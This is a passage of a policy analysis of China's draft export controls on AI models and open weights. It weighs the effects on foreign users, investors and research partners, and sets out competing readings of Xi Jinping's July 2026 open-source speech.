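The draft leaves paid online services alone, so Chinese developers can still earn income from customers who are willing to send them their data. But many customers choose open weights to avoid doing that. BOFIT mentions press reports that Siemens has been trying Chinese open models in its own systems. If new versions stopped appearing, a company like that might switch to an American open model rather than use a Chinese API. The Chinese developer would lose little income at first, because such a user had probably paid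 it very little. The greater danger is that engineers abroad would get used to another company's models and later buy that company's services.

American developers arguing against a ban by Washington have described what losing access to Chinese models would mean. Suhail Doshi, founder of the AI infrastructure company Particle, told reporters that hundreds of companies would go out of business at once because they would have to switch to expensive closed models. Harry Godfrey, executive director of the Little Tech Association, which organised the start-ups' letter, asked the government for targeted restrictions rather than sweeping ones. A Chinese limit would hurt American developers more slowly, because it would cover only new releases.

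Larger companies joined the campaign two days later with a letter, led by Nvidia and Microsoft, that presented open-weight models as key to American technological leadership (Fortune, 2026). 张颖 counts 133 signatories by 28 July, including OpenAI but not Anthropic. Some signatories stand to gain from cheap models. Huang, for example, expects such models to spread the use of AI and increase demand for chips, which Nvidia sells. The signatories' support was still valuable to Beijing. MOFCOM cited the opposition from American companies in its statement of 27 July, and it would have looked foolish if it had then cut those companies off itself.

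Controls could also make it harder to raise money. Graylin reports that central and local governments in China want shares in AI start-ups, and that companies planning to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can count against them there. A licence requirement may also count against them, since foreign investors would have to consider whether officials might delay the next model. Published thresholds reduce this uncertainty, but the vague ranking test brings some of it back.

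The danger to research partnerships looks smaller, because the draft exempts published papers and promises automatic licences for joint research that uses resources abroad. The controls would mainly hinder informal work, such as a Chinese lab sharing an unfinished training method with a European university before they have a formal project. Some foreign researchers would rather find another partner than wait for a Chinese lab to work out whether it needs a licence.

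Even without controls, Chinese companies may not keep their best models open. Lab leaders told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to close their weights, and described Alibaba's decision to keep some models closed as commercial. A company several months behind its American rivals has good reason to give its model away. If Chinese models catch up, their developers will find it easier to charge for them, and the government will have more to protect.

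### Xi Jinping's speech and the July report

On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech that promoted open source and called AI a public good. According to the Chinese edition of Global Times, he said AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo performance. He also promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries. Four days later, the Financial Times reported that his government was considering limits on downloads of Chinese models.

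One explanation is that parts of the government disagreed about the policy. An industry ministry official celebrated 10 billion downloads the day before the report, while MOFCOM was asking companies about restricting them. Graylin considered such a disagreement possible, but he also thought that the labs he spoke to might not have been told, or that the restrictions might be narrower than the news reports suggested. Ministries with different responsibilities often disagree, and the harsher options that Reuters' sources described in early July make more sense as one side of an argument than as settled policy.

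The other explanation is that Beijing always intended to share ordinary technology and keep control of the frontier. Xi's speech is consistent with this. One of the four points in Loke's summary of it combines awareness of risk with keeping AI safe and controllable. She expected regulators to forbid clear misuse and consider different tiers of risk, but not to impose a blanket ban on open models. In October the spokesperson also presented safety and openness as parts of one policy, and MOFCOM issued the draft jointly with the Ministry of Science and Technology.

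The October draft fits Loke's forecast fairly well, but it divides technology more by how a company supplies it than by whether a model is ordinary or frontier. It treats technology that a company offers to everyone, or as an online service, differently from technology that the company transfers privately to a foreign business. A developer could publish even the strongest Chinese general model with an automatic licence, unless one of the bans applied. The legal scholars' three tiers, which would have kept the most sensitive models in China, are much closer to a deliberate split by capability.

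Both explanations are probably partly right. Officials probably agreed from the start that China should promote open models while keeping some control, but in July they had not decided how much control to apply to the best ones. By October the supporters of open releases had mostly won that argument.

The draft is still in some tension with the speech. Loke argues that Xi's idea of openness goes beyond publishing weights to sharing know-how and infrastructure so that others can build their own AI. The draft would require an ordinary licence most often for exporting that know-how and infrastructure. A company in Kenya could download a leading Chinese model for free, but a Chinese developer might need a licence to teach the company unpublished methods for training one. MOFCOM's promise of easier exports within the World AI Cooperation Organization could resolve this for member countries if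 officials apply it generously enough.
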